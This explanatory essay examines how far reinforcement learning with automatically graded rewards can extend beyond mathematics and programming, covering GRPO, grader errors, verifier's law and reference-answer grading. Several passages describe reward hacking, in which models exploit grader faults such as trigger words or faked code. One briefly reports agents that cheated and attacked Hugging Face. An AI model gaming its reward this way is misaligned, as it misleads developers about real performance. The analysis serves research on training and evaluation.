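# Which domains will yield to reinforcement learning: how far current AI training methods extend beyond math, science and programming

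## The question, and the training method behind it

Large language models are programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Over the past two years they have improved fastest in mathematics and programming. Companies now train them in these fields with reinforcement learning (RL). A model makes attempts at a task, a grader gives each attempt a score, called a reward, and the training program changes the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. RL needs very many rewards, and in mathematics and programming a computer can supply them by comparing an answer with the correct one or by running the code. Nobody has an equally dependable program for grading a legal brief, a business strategy or a research proposal.

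In 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asked, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, where beyond mathematics and coding a computer can grade answers to hard problems, and how far improvement on automatically graded tasks will carry over to other work. Both questions depend on the reward, so it helps to understand first how training uses it.

### From imitation to reinforcement

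Developers first pre-train a language model on an enormous quantity of text, most of which people wrote. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability for every token that could come next, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. As Toner points out, this stage pushes the model towards recreating patterns in human writing.

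In reinforcement learning, the model gets a problem but no solution to copy. It writes out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, and then an answer. The training program makes that chain of thought more probable if the answer is right and less probable if it is wrong.

Developers had already used RL on language models for some years, mostly with rewards based on people's preferences. Raters compared pairs of answers, and a second model trained on those comparisons produced the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, describes training that replaces the second model with a checking function, and it introduced the name RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The function may compare the final answer to a math problem with an answer key, or run code against tests. It usually returns 1 for success and 0 for failure.

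### One group of attempts, worked through

A reward of 1 means little by itself. On an easy problem nearly every attempt earns it, while on a hard one a single success is worth a great deal. The training program therefore needs a baseline. Proximal policy optimization, an older algorithm, takes the baseline from an additional model that predicts the score and is typically about as large as the model in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper substitute: let the model attempt the same question several times, and use the group's average reward. The algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and the quantity at its centre is the advantage:

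advantage of an attempt = reward of that attempt − mean reward of its group

Suppose a model attempts a problem four times and the grader returns 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5, so the first and fourth attempts have an advantage of +0.5 and the second and third have an advantage of −0.5. The training program then makes every token of the first and fourth attempts somewhat more probable and every token of the second and third less probable. The updated model attempts other problems, and the cycle repeats thousands of times. Because each adjustment covers the whole attempt, it also reinforces any clumsy or mistaken steps in a successful attempt. The method therefore needs many attempts to separate the steps that help from those that just happened to appear in successful attempts.

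DeepSeek's version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they differ. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected that the division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, keeps only the subtraction. The table gives both versions for groups of four.

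| Rewards | Mean | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt | After division (correct / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 / −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – / 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 / – |

This arithmetic is not specific to mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a learned model, not from an answer key. GRPO accepts any number as a reward and makes the model more likely to produce higher-scoring outputs, whether or not they are good. In principle, then, the method can work wherever rewards are trustworthy, on one condition.

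### When every attempt fails

The model can learn only if it sometimes succeeds. If all four attempts score zero, their mean is zero, every advantage is zero, and the parameters don't change. The same happens if all four score one, though the model then has little left to gain. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves a more general result for right-or-wrong rewards. If *k* of *G* attempts succeed, a GRPO update moves the model away from the average wrong attempt and towards the average right one, scaled by √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*. This factor is largest when half the attempts succeed and zero when they all succeed or all fail.

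Unanimous groups are common. A model that solves a given problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 66% of cases (0.95 to the eighth power). Making 64 attempts lowers this to about 4% but requires eight times as much sampling. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only problems with mixed results. This speeds up training but doesn't help with problems the model never solves. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's guide to failing runs, lists zero reward as the first symptom. Its first checks are whether rewards vary within a group and whether the grading program extracts the model's answers correctly.

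*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested the barrier by training a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the tip of one arm. On networks with ten arms of ten nodes each, the model never succeeded before training, and none of four RL methods changed that, although three included features meant to help when successes are rare. All four methods worked on networks with three arms of three nodes, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training. The model eventually learned to solve the large networks through ordinary RL when the training data also included an equal share of networks with five arms of five nodes.

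Some easier examples didn't help. After training on a mixture that included two-armed networks, the model often explored only two branches before answering, which is useless when there are ten. The experiment used one small model on one artificial puzzle, and the researchers deliberately left out the usual remedy of first showing the model worked solutions. The central result is more robust than these limits suggest, because it follows from the formula.

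Mathematics met the condition early. Liu and colleagues tested several base models (models before RL) and found that all of them reached some correct answers within eight attempts. One, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 69% of a standard set of 500 competition problems, possibly because its pre-training text already contained questions paired with answers. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) reviews the later evidence and concludes that RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more likely and rarely produces ones that the base model could not reach. Training for longer, or on progressively harder tasks, can go further, but it still builds on skills the base model has. A perfect grader in a new field would therefore achieve little if the base model never produced an answer that passed.

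### Why mathematics and programming came first

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, the model that made this kind of training widely known. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* placed it in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and reported that its performance kept improving with more RL and with more time to work on each answer. OpenAI disclosed little about the method, but DeepSeek published much more. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company created R1-Zero by applying GRPO to a base model without showing it any worked solutions. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. The reward followed fixed rules. A program checked the final answer or ran the code against test cases, and answers in the required format earned a further reward. Average accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6%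 to 77.9%.

The run took 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million graded attempts. At five minutes each, human graders would have needed some 440,000 hours, or more than 200 working years. This is the core of Toner's explanation of why the two fields came first. Human grading is expensive and, worse, slow, and fewer people can grade harder tasks. When a program does the grading, the main limit on how long a company can train is its computing power, which it can buy. An essay from the research organisation Epoch AI cites an estimate that the RL phase of R1 cost only about $1 million, while leading companies often spent tens of millions on pre-training. Companies therefore had plenty of room to spend more on RL. An automatic grader is also useful after training, because the model can produce many answers to a question and the grader can pick out the best.

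AI companies had reasons to work on coding besides automatic grading. Toner mentions that it had already proved lucrative and that the companies have plenty of programmers on hand to judge the results. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, adds that the companies badly want to automate their own research, much of which is software. Programming's lead over other fields therefore reflects where companies put their effort as well as what a computer can check, so the size of that lead is a poor measure of how much automatic grading alone contributes.

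*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero performed poorly in broader areas such as writing, which its training had not covered. For the finished R1 model, DeepSeek also trained the model to imitate selected examples and, for general requests, added rewards from learned models of what people prefer. It used those learned rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final RL stage, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model raises its reward by exploiting faults in the grader without doing the task better.

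Where automatic grading works, scores have since climbed steeply. FrontierMath is a set of original problems by professional mathematicians, and those in its hardest tier, Tier 4, can take experts weeks to solve. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a record of 13%, set by OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for a successor. Neither score is exact, because both predate a June 2026 revision, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI funded the benchmark and can see many of the problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro did not do significantly better on those than on the ones Epoch withheld.

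Open problems are a harder test because a model cannot have already seen the answer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to ten results from an internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model, on problems where OpenAI said the main result had not improved for at least a decade. OpenAI said each result cost under $2,000. Willison noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, avoids that gap by fixing the list of problems in advance. It uses 68 unsolved conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, sets a budget of $300 for each, and requires the model to write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%. Bloom had picked conjectures that were both significant and difficult, according to Epoch AI's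 *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, so a low score is little evidence of how a model would do on more typical open problems.

In programming, the usual measure comes from METR, an organisation that estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a human professional. Wiblin reported in July 2026 that the best models had reached the top of METR's scale and often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours. However, the tasks are clearly specified, and the people who set the comparison times were new to the code, so a programmer who knew it well might need far less time. By METR's rule of thumb, models that succeed half the time always complete about a third of the tasks and never complete another third.

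### Why at least one answer has to be good

Toner argues that AI can keep advancing rapidly only if at least one of her two questions turns out well for developers. If companies can build dependable graders for many kinds of work, they can repeat in each what they did in mathematics, and it matters less whether skill carries over. If skill carries over widely, they can keep training on mathematics and code, and other abilities will improve without graders of their own. If neither happens, RL will keep raising scores where a computer already does the grading, but progress elsewhere will depend on imitation and on rewards that people assign by hand, neither of which companies can expand just by buying more chips.

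The argument assumes that RL remains the main source of rapid improvement. A large advance in pre-training, or a method nobody has published yet, could bring rapid improvement to other fields even if both answers were poor. Without such an advance, progress there would still continue, but more slowly and less evenly.

Even if skills carry over only in part, they could take a model from no successes in a new field to a few, and RL needs a few successes to start. Small sets of tasks graded by humans might then be enough to train the model the rest of the way, which is roughly what Toner expects.

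## What makes a task trainable

RL needs a reward that developers can trust and afford, and some tasks supply one far more readily than others. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), tried to state what separates them. He starts from problems that take much longer to solve than to check. A Sudoku may need many false starts, but anyone can confirm a finished grid in moments. His "verifier's law" ("verifier" is a common name for a grader) has two parts. The ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily one can check the answers, and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to check. Wei breaks checkability down into five properties:

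- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees which answers are good.
- **Speed:** checking an answer takes a few seconds at most.
- **Scale:** many answers can go through the check at the same time.
- **Low noise:** the score follows the real quality of the answer as closely as possible.
- **Continuous reward:** it is easy to rank many answers to the same problem, not just to pass or fail them.

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, offered a shorter list (quoted in Willison, 2025). He asks how far an AI can "practice" a task. The environment has to be resettable, so a new attempt can start; efficient, so the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automated process can score each one.

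OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives more practical advice to customers who train the company's models on their own tasks, through a service that OpenAI is now winding down. Before training, customers should check that qualified experts, working independently with the same information as the model, reach the same answer. The model should already succeed some of the time, and a lucky guess should not earn a high reward.

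The lists differ mainly in what they describe. Wei's five properties concern the grader. Karpathy adds the setting in which the model acts, which rules out some tasks that are easy to score. A salesperson knows at once whether a client has signed, but cannot repeat the meeting with a client who has forgotten the first one. But Karpathy's wording would admit an automated process that scores answers badly, because he requires neither agreement nor accuracy. OpenAI's advice also covers the model, so a task may be trainable for one model but not for a weaker one. OpenAI also warns about guessing, which Wei's list omits. A multiple-choice question with four options and an answer key is quick and easy to grade, but a quarter of blind guesses receive full reward, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before them.

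Wei and OpenAI both ask for agreement, but a company can test only OpenAI's version in advance, by giving several experts the same cases and comparing their answers. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that where people irreducibly disagree, no grader with fixed verdicts can be perfectly accurate. If 60% of editors would accept an ending and 40% would reject it, either verdict contradicts at least 40% of them. A developer can narrow the task until the experts agree, or settle for the majority's taste. Even high agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, since experts who learned from the same textbook can share its mistakes.

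### Definite answers and easy checks

Toner argues that a definite answer may still be hard to check, objecting to what many people said when the first reasoning models appeared, that they worked well on questions with a clearly right or wrong answer. Whether a chemical reaction will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it out takes a laboratory experiment. A poem that must satisfy a set of constraints has no single correct version, but the constraints are easy to check, so writing the poem suits RL better than predicting the reaction does. However, the check covers only the constraints, so a model could learn to meet all of them and still write bad poems.

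Preparation can make a task much easier to check. Wei's examples are the answer key to a mathematics competition and thorough test cases for a program. Someone does the hard work once, and each check afterwards takes almost no effort. This made it practical to grade millions of attempts by R1-Zero. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up checking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but a correct answer may not be on the list.

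Web research also benefits because its answers are often easier to check than to find. Answering a question from the BrowseComp benchmark can require visiting hundreds of websites, while checking a proposed answer takes a direct search. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) compared the number of tool calls (such as web searches) that models needed to find and to check answers. Checking took fewer calls on most of the benchmarks, and the difference grew as the questions got harder.

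The person who prepares the check can also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grader errors, reports faulty reference solutions for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark. When researchers gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, models' measured success rates fell by up to 29%. Language models cannot yet dependably replace human test writers. In one study, 62% of the tests that a model wrote to repair a faulty suite rejected the known correct solution.

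Even if a checking program is flawless, someone still has to decide what it should check. The programmer Alperen Keles points out that two people would hardly ever write the same tests for the same system. Formal proofs have a similar limit, because Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the problem its author intended.

### When checking is the harder part

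Wei accepts that his asymmetry has exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a similar division when language models graded solutions. Checking brought larger gains on Sudoku, which is hard to solve and easy to check, than on tasks such as multiplying matrices, where the checker usually has to redo the calculation.

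The LessWrong post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* raises a more radical objection. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. One reply compares this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is too close to six inches to measure easily, the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a checker in practice can send back unclear cases and need not settle every possible one. The counterargument is that checking becomes hard when someone is looking for wrong answers that will pass.

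RL creates much the same pressure without anyone intending it, because the model makes an enormous number of attempts and training reinforces whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers. Task designers can still follow the advice to send unclear answers back by requiring evidence along with the answer. For instance, no one knows a quick way to tell whether a very large number is the product of exactly two primes, but if the answer has to include the two primes, a computer can check it at once. Requiring evidence helps less in software security. A programmer can usually confirm a specific flaw once someone has pointed it out, but confirming that no flaws remain may be impossible. Rewarding a model for finding flaws is therefore much easier than rewarding it for writing flawless code.

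Keles raises the opposite objection, that a task can be perfectly checkable and still resist training. Anyone can check a proposed prime factorisation by multiplying the factors. Yet he doubts that such checks, however many, would teach a model to factor arbitrary numbers, because a failed attempt doesn't show how wrong it was. In chess or programming, one failed attempt can be better than another, and comparing them shows what to change. Keles concludes that progress must be checkable as well as the final answer. He exaggerates when he suggests that nobody has essentially improved on trial and error for factoring. Mathematicians know far faster methods, though none is fast enough for the largest numbers used in cryptography.

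GRPO's arithmetic supports his objection, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all score zero. Wei partly anticipates this in his fifth property, but he adds that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems can produce a continuous reward. That average measures the model's overall performance, but it can't be used to rank ten failed attempts at the same problem, and the model would need such a ranking to improve.

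### Is the law a finding?

Part of the law is true by definition. Wei treats being able to check solutions as equivalent to being able to create an RL environment, and derives the law from that equivalence. If "checkable" means "suitable for RL", no experiment could show that checkable tasks are unsuitable for it.

His evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also observes that benchmarks without the first four properties would have trouble becoming popular. The historical record therefore contains few hard-to-check benchmarks, so it shows that AI did well on the tasks researchers found convenient to measure, but not that it made less progress on tasks that are hard to check.

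Wei makes one testable prediction, that any solvable problem with all five properties will be solved within a few years. He cites as support AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes and tests candidate solutions and has worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons. GPT-6 Astra solved hardly any of the open Erdős problems, although Lean can check the proofs. That result looks less favourable to the prediction but doesn't refute it, because a pass-or-fail proof check lacks the fifth property and nobody knows how many of the problems current methods can solve. The prediction is also hard to refute because it covers only solvable problems, so an unsolved problem counts against it only if someone shows by other means that a solution is within reach.

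A fair test would rate many tasks for checkability in advance and then track how fast AI improved on each. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) have done the first half in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*. They had a language model score 17,951 tasks from a US database of occupations on eight dimensions, including how one could verify the result and how easily one could simulate the setting. Tasks that require a body score zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, tax preparers score 71, above the average of 56 for computing and mathematical occupations. The researchers have not yet compared the scores with actual automation. Their index also weights all eight dimensions equally, so convenient software can make up for the lack of a good grader. In real training, that lack would be a serious obstacle.

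In one of their comparisons, which covers work that people can do on a computer, the index correlates only weakly (0.38) with an established measure of how much time language models can save. Editors, writers and physicists score high on time saved and low on suitability for RL. Models can evidently be useful where RL is difficult, presumably because they learned much of what the work requires in pre-training. The law therefore works best as a checklist for where RL can add to that ability, and a task that passes may still be too hard.

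### What random grader errors do

Every real grader makes mistakes, and a short calculation shows when they matter. Suppose the grader accepts correct answers at rate *a* and wrong answers at rate *b*, and the model is correct with probability *p*. Accepted answers earn 1 and rejected answers earn 0. Correct answers then contribute *ap* to the average reward and wrong ones contribute *b*(1 − *p*), which add up to:

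expected reward = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*p*

A perfect grader has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the expected reward equals the model's accuracy, *p*. With *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.10, the expected reward is 0.10 + 0.80*p*, which still rises with accuracy, but only 80% as steeply. The constant 0.10 has no effect on training, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. If half the attempts are correct, a correct answer has an expected advantage of +0.4 and a wrong one −0.4, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 under a perfect grader.

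As long as *a* is greater than *b*, random errors weaken the training signal but don't reverse it. If the two are equal, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if *b* is greater, training favours wrong answers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived this result for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?* and tested it by corrupting the rewards of a small model learning to write Python. Accuracy rose when *a* − *b* was positive and fell when it was negative. In their theory, random errors that leave *a* − *b* positive slow learning but don't change the final result, so with *a* − *b* = 0.5 training takes roughly twice as many steps as with error-free rewards.

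Many ordinary graders pass this test easily. On a standard set of 500 competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so *a* − *b* was about 0.90. A language model used as the grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so *a* − *b* was about 0.50.

But actual training runs are finite, and noise harms them more than the theory predicts. In the Python experiment, final accuracy was 20.8% with clean rewards but only 14.6% to 16.0% when *a* − *b* was 0.3. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. One model reached 72% on the same competition problems, compared with 76% with clean rewards, but another collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30%.

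*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is more pessimistic. Models trained with faulty answer keys did clearly worse than those trained on clean data, and five algorithms intended to improve on GRPO did no better. However, the incorrect keys came from the model's own wrong answers, according to Gupta and Joshi, so the errors were not random and rewarded mistakes the model was already inclined to make.

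### When a bad answer scores best

Some bad answers might pass the grader 98% of the time, perhaps because they open with a certain phrase, while correct answers still pass 90% of the time and ordinary wrong answers 10%. The table shows the effect at three points in training, with shares of attempts chosen for illustration.

| Point in training | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Exploit | Average reward | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of the exploit |
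|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.51 | +0.39 | +0.47 |
| Middle | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.91 | −0.01 | +0.07 |
| Late | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0.97 | −0.07 | +0.01 |

A correct answer earns an average reward of 0.90, an ordinary wrong answer 0.10, and the exploit 0.98. Training looks successful at first because the gap between correct and ordinary wrong answers is ten times the gap between the exploit and correct answers, so ordinary mistakes disappear long before the exploit takes over. Once the model's average reward exceeds 0.90, correct answers score below average and training makes them less likely. An audit before training would probably have missed the danger, because when only 1% of attempts use the exploit, the grader accepts about 12% of all bad answers, compared with 10% without it.

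This is reward hacking in its general form. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) identifies it by a rising reward combined with falling correctness. A developer who watches only the reward cannot see the fall in correctness, so the paper proposes also checking a sample of answers independently.

Reward hacking requires no cunning, though the name suggests it. The AI blogger Beren (2026) prefers to call it a misspecified reward, because training does maximize the reward that developers set, but that reward is highest for behavior they didn't want. A grader that checks only final answers can't distinguish an honest solution from one copied from a stolen answer key. Beren cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Beren, the agents lacked files that their task required, so they could score only by cheating.

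In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums with decimals and deliberately created exploits by altering the grader to accept any answer that contained a chosen word. With the unaltered grader, one model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the word was "Certainly", the same model learned to put it before mostly sound calculations, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", it learned to write imitation computer code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. A grader that wrongly rejected correct answers in a common format only delayed learning, because the model switched to another format.

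The faults were artificial and the task was narrow, but the contrast gives designers a reason to reject doubtful answers. However, a grader that rejects nearly everything brings back the problem of zero rewards.

Models don't exploit every fault. Like a correct answer, an exploit must appear among the model's attempts before training can reinforce it, and it must earn enough reward. In the same series of experiments, models did not learn to use a trigger word that worked only half the time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined natural faults in the tests for a set of basic Python problems and found that close to half of the undeserved reward went to wrong code. Gupta and Joshi report that these faults inflated the training reward by about 8 points but did not affect accuracy on other problems.

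A grader's error rates can also change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without an answer key that accepted 32% of wrong answers from weak models but 83% from strong ones, whose mistakes are presumably more convincing. Developers therefore need to audit a grader throughout training, which is harder in fields where the audit requires an expert. Training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model often applies as the grader, has also led to measurable reward hacking.

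### Eight tasks compared

Checkability depends on the grader as well as the task. A computer simulation can score a drug candidate quickly but may be badly wrong about its effect on patients, while a clinical trial is far more informative but takes years. The table therefore lists a grader for each task, and its ratings apply once any preparation, such as writing the tests, is complete. The ratings are the author's judgement, not measurements.

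A task's strengths and weaknesses should not be averaged, because one serious weakness can be enough to prevent large-scale training. Poor ranking is the easiest weakness to tolerate, provided the model sometimes succeeds. Company strategy does badly in every respect, because a company can try only one strategy at a time, can't restart the market to try another, and may owe its results to luck. The greatest difficulty with short stories is that readers often disagree.

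| Task | Grader | Agreement | Speed | Scale | Low noise | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function in a program | Unit tests | High | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Obscure fact on the web | Answer key | High | High | High | High | Low |
| Tax return | Correct return for the same records | High | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Contract review | Lawyers' list of known problems | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium |
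| Medical advice | Model applying doctors' criteria | Medium | High | High | Low to medium | Medium |
| Drug candidate | Clinical trial | High | Low | Low | Medium to high | Medium |
| Company strategy | Later business results | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Short story | Panel of readers | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

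## Grading against a known answer outside math and code

Many questions in medicine, law, economics and chemistry have a known answer that experts word in different ways. A doctor may write "heart attack" where the answer key has "myocardial infarction", and a program that requires an exact match gives that answer no reward. Researchers have tried several ways of grading against the key without requiring the same wording.

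A short economics question helps to compare them. A café raises the price of a coffee from $4 to $5, and weekly sales fall from 200 cups to 160. What is the price elasticity of demand, meaning the percentage change in sales divided by the percentage change in price? The answer key gives −0.8, because sales fell by 20% and the price rose by 25%. An exact-match program would reject a model's answer of −4/5, which is the same number written as a fraction. It would also reject 0.8, although economists often leave out the minus sign. And it would reject −1, the result under the midpoint method, which measures each change against the average of the old and new values.

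### Comparing answers with a model

The most direct remedy is to have a second language model grade the attempt. The grader receives the question, the reference answer and the attempt, and returns 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. On the café question, a good grader would accept −4/5 and probably 0.8. It would probably reject −1, although the midpoint method, which economists also teach, gives that answer.

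The grader needs to see the question because the question determines which differences between an answer and the reference matter. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, give the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π. The two differ if a problem asks for an exact value, but either may be acceptable in an applied problem.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built *VerifyBench* to measure how often such graders are right. They collected questions from 41 sources, generated answers with 22 models and had at least two people check each answer they used. The benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. The best grader, Qwen3-32B, correctly judged 95.8% of the answers. A second set, VerifyBench-Hard, contains 1,000 answers on which five strong models had split three to two over whether the answer was correct, and no grader reached 73% accuracy on it.

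Zhao and colleagues tested a newer model on both sets and on SCI-VerifyBench, a set of science questions. They also tested their own system, AutoVerifier, which turns a grader's recurring mistakes into small checking programs and leaves the remaining cases to the model.

| Grader | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 50.6% | 70.8% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% | – |
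| GPT-5.4-Mini | 96.3% | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini with AutoVerifier | 96.8% | 92.4% | 89.9% |

Exact matching's scores here overstate how well it works. Half the answers in VerifyBench are wrong, as are 71% of those in VerifyBench-Hard, so a program that rejected every answer would score about the same as exact matching. On the hard cases, GPT-4o barely beat that score, while GPT-5.4-Mini clearly beat it. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 of the remaining disagreements and attributed 53 to labelling problems or ambiguity and 27 to the grader. The café answer of −1 is ambiguous in this way.

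These accuracies also indicate how well a grader would work in training, which depends on *a* − *b*, the gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. On a set with equal numbers of each, the gap is twice the accuracy minus one, or 0.92 for Qwen3-32B. Much of the grader's reliability comes from the answer key. When Yan and colleagues withheld the reference answers, the same model's accuracy fell to 78.9% and the gap to 0.58.

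Because the grader has to run on every attempt, developers often prefer a small model. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to grade answers to medical and graduate-level science questions. That model scored only 73% on VerifyBench, though grading in the 2026 paper may have been easier because the model saw only the final answer and not the reasoning. Yan and colleagues found that a grader's accuracy matters. They used different graders to select solutions to math problems, then trained a model to imitate the selected solutions. Solutions selected by a grader with 92% accuracy on VerifyBench produced a better model than those selected by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

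There is less evidence from law or medicine. More than half the answers in VerifyBench are to math problems. Qwen3-32B's accuracy drops to 90.4% on text answers that it must compare by meaning, and questions in law and medicine often require such answers. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for reward hacking, so their figures may not hold for answers that exploit the grader's faults.

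### Rewarding reasoning that makes the answer likely

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, dispensed with the grader. Their method, VeriFree, relies on the fact that a language model assigns a probability to any text, including text it did not write. The model first reasons about the question. A program then puts the reference answer where the model's own answer would go and calculates how probable the model considers it. That probability is the reward:

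reward of reasoning *z* = P(reference answer | question, *z*)

Training maximises the average of this reward over all the reasoning the model produces. Suppose that after some piece of reasoning the model would write the reference answer 60% of the time. An exact-match program would score each answer 1 or 0, averaging 0.6 over many attempts, while VeriFree gives the reasoning 0.6 directly. Zhou and colleagues prove that if only one wording counts as correct, the two rewards change the model in the same way on average, and VeriFree's updates are never noisier. VeriFree also saves the memory and computing power that a second model would need.

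Each update makes high-reward reasoning more probable. It also makes the reference answer more probable after that reasoning, in proportion to the reward. Without this weighting, the model would learn to write the reference answer even after reasoning that supports a wrong one.

The table applies the method to the café question, with invented probabilities. VeriFree's baseline for each attempt is the average reward of the other attempts.

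| Attempt | Exact match | Likely verdict of a model grader | VeriFree reward | VeriFree advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4/5 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | +0.54 |
| 0.8, without the minus sign | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| −1, by the midpoint method | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.33 |

The attempt that ends in the decimal contains the same sound calculation as the one that ends in the fraction, yet training makes it less likely because it writes the answer differently. This can happen with real data too. One training question asks what type of object astronomers determine distances to using a certain relation. The model answered "Cepheid variables", but the reference answer was "cepheid variable stars". Zhou and colleagues argue that one reference answer is usually enough. When they added equivalent answers to a set of math problems, results improved only slightly.

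For their main experiment, they trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from the web, all with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. For comparison, they trained the same models with a 1.5-billion-parameter grader. The tests were multiple-choice, so a program could mark them. These are the results of the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers many academic subjects.

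| Subject | Before RL | RL with a model grader | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 66.2% | 71.1% | 73.5% |
| Economics | 69.0% | 74.2% | 74.8% |
| Health | 60.4% | 64.9% | 64.3% |
| Law | 31.4% | 35.4% | 37.3% |
| Mathematics | 75.0% | 81.8% | 85.3% |
| All subjects | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |

Both methods improved results in every subject listed, most of all in mathematics. Some of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the required format, which base models often fail to do. The two methods performed similarly. VeriFree scored about one point higher on SuperGPQA, another broad benchmark, but with the smallest model, of 1.7 billion parameters, the grader-based method scored 36.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 30.3% for VeriFree.

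VeriFree did less well in an outside test. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) ran it on an older Qwen model and measured an average of 49.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for a model trained with a grader. The researchers had an interest in the outcome because they were also testing their own method, which scored 53.6%. Still, the two sets of results suggest VeriFree roughly matches a small grader but doesn't reliably beat one. Neither comparison included a grader as accurate as GPT-5.4-Mini.

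Yu and colleagues also start from the probability of the reference answer, but they average the probabilities of its tokens instead of multiplying them as VeriFree does, which makes the result less sensitive to the choice of a single word. For example, a three-token answer might have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 because the model is more likely to use a synonym for the first word. Raising the first probability to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the average only from 0.54 to 0.55.

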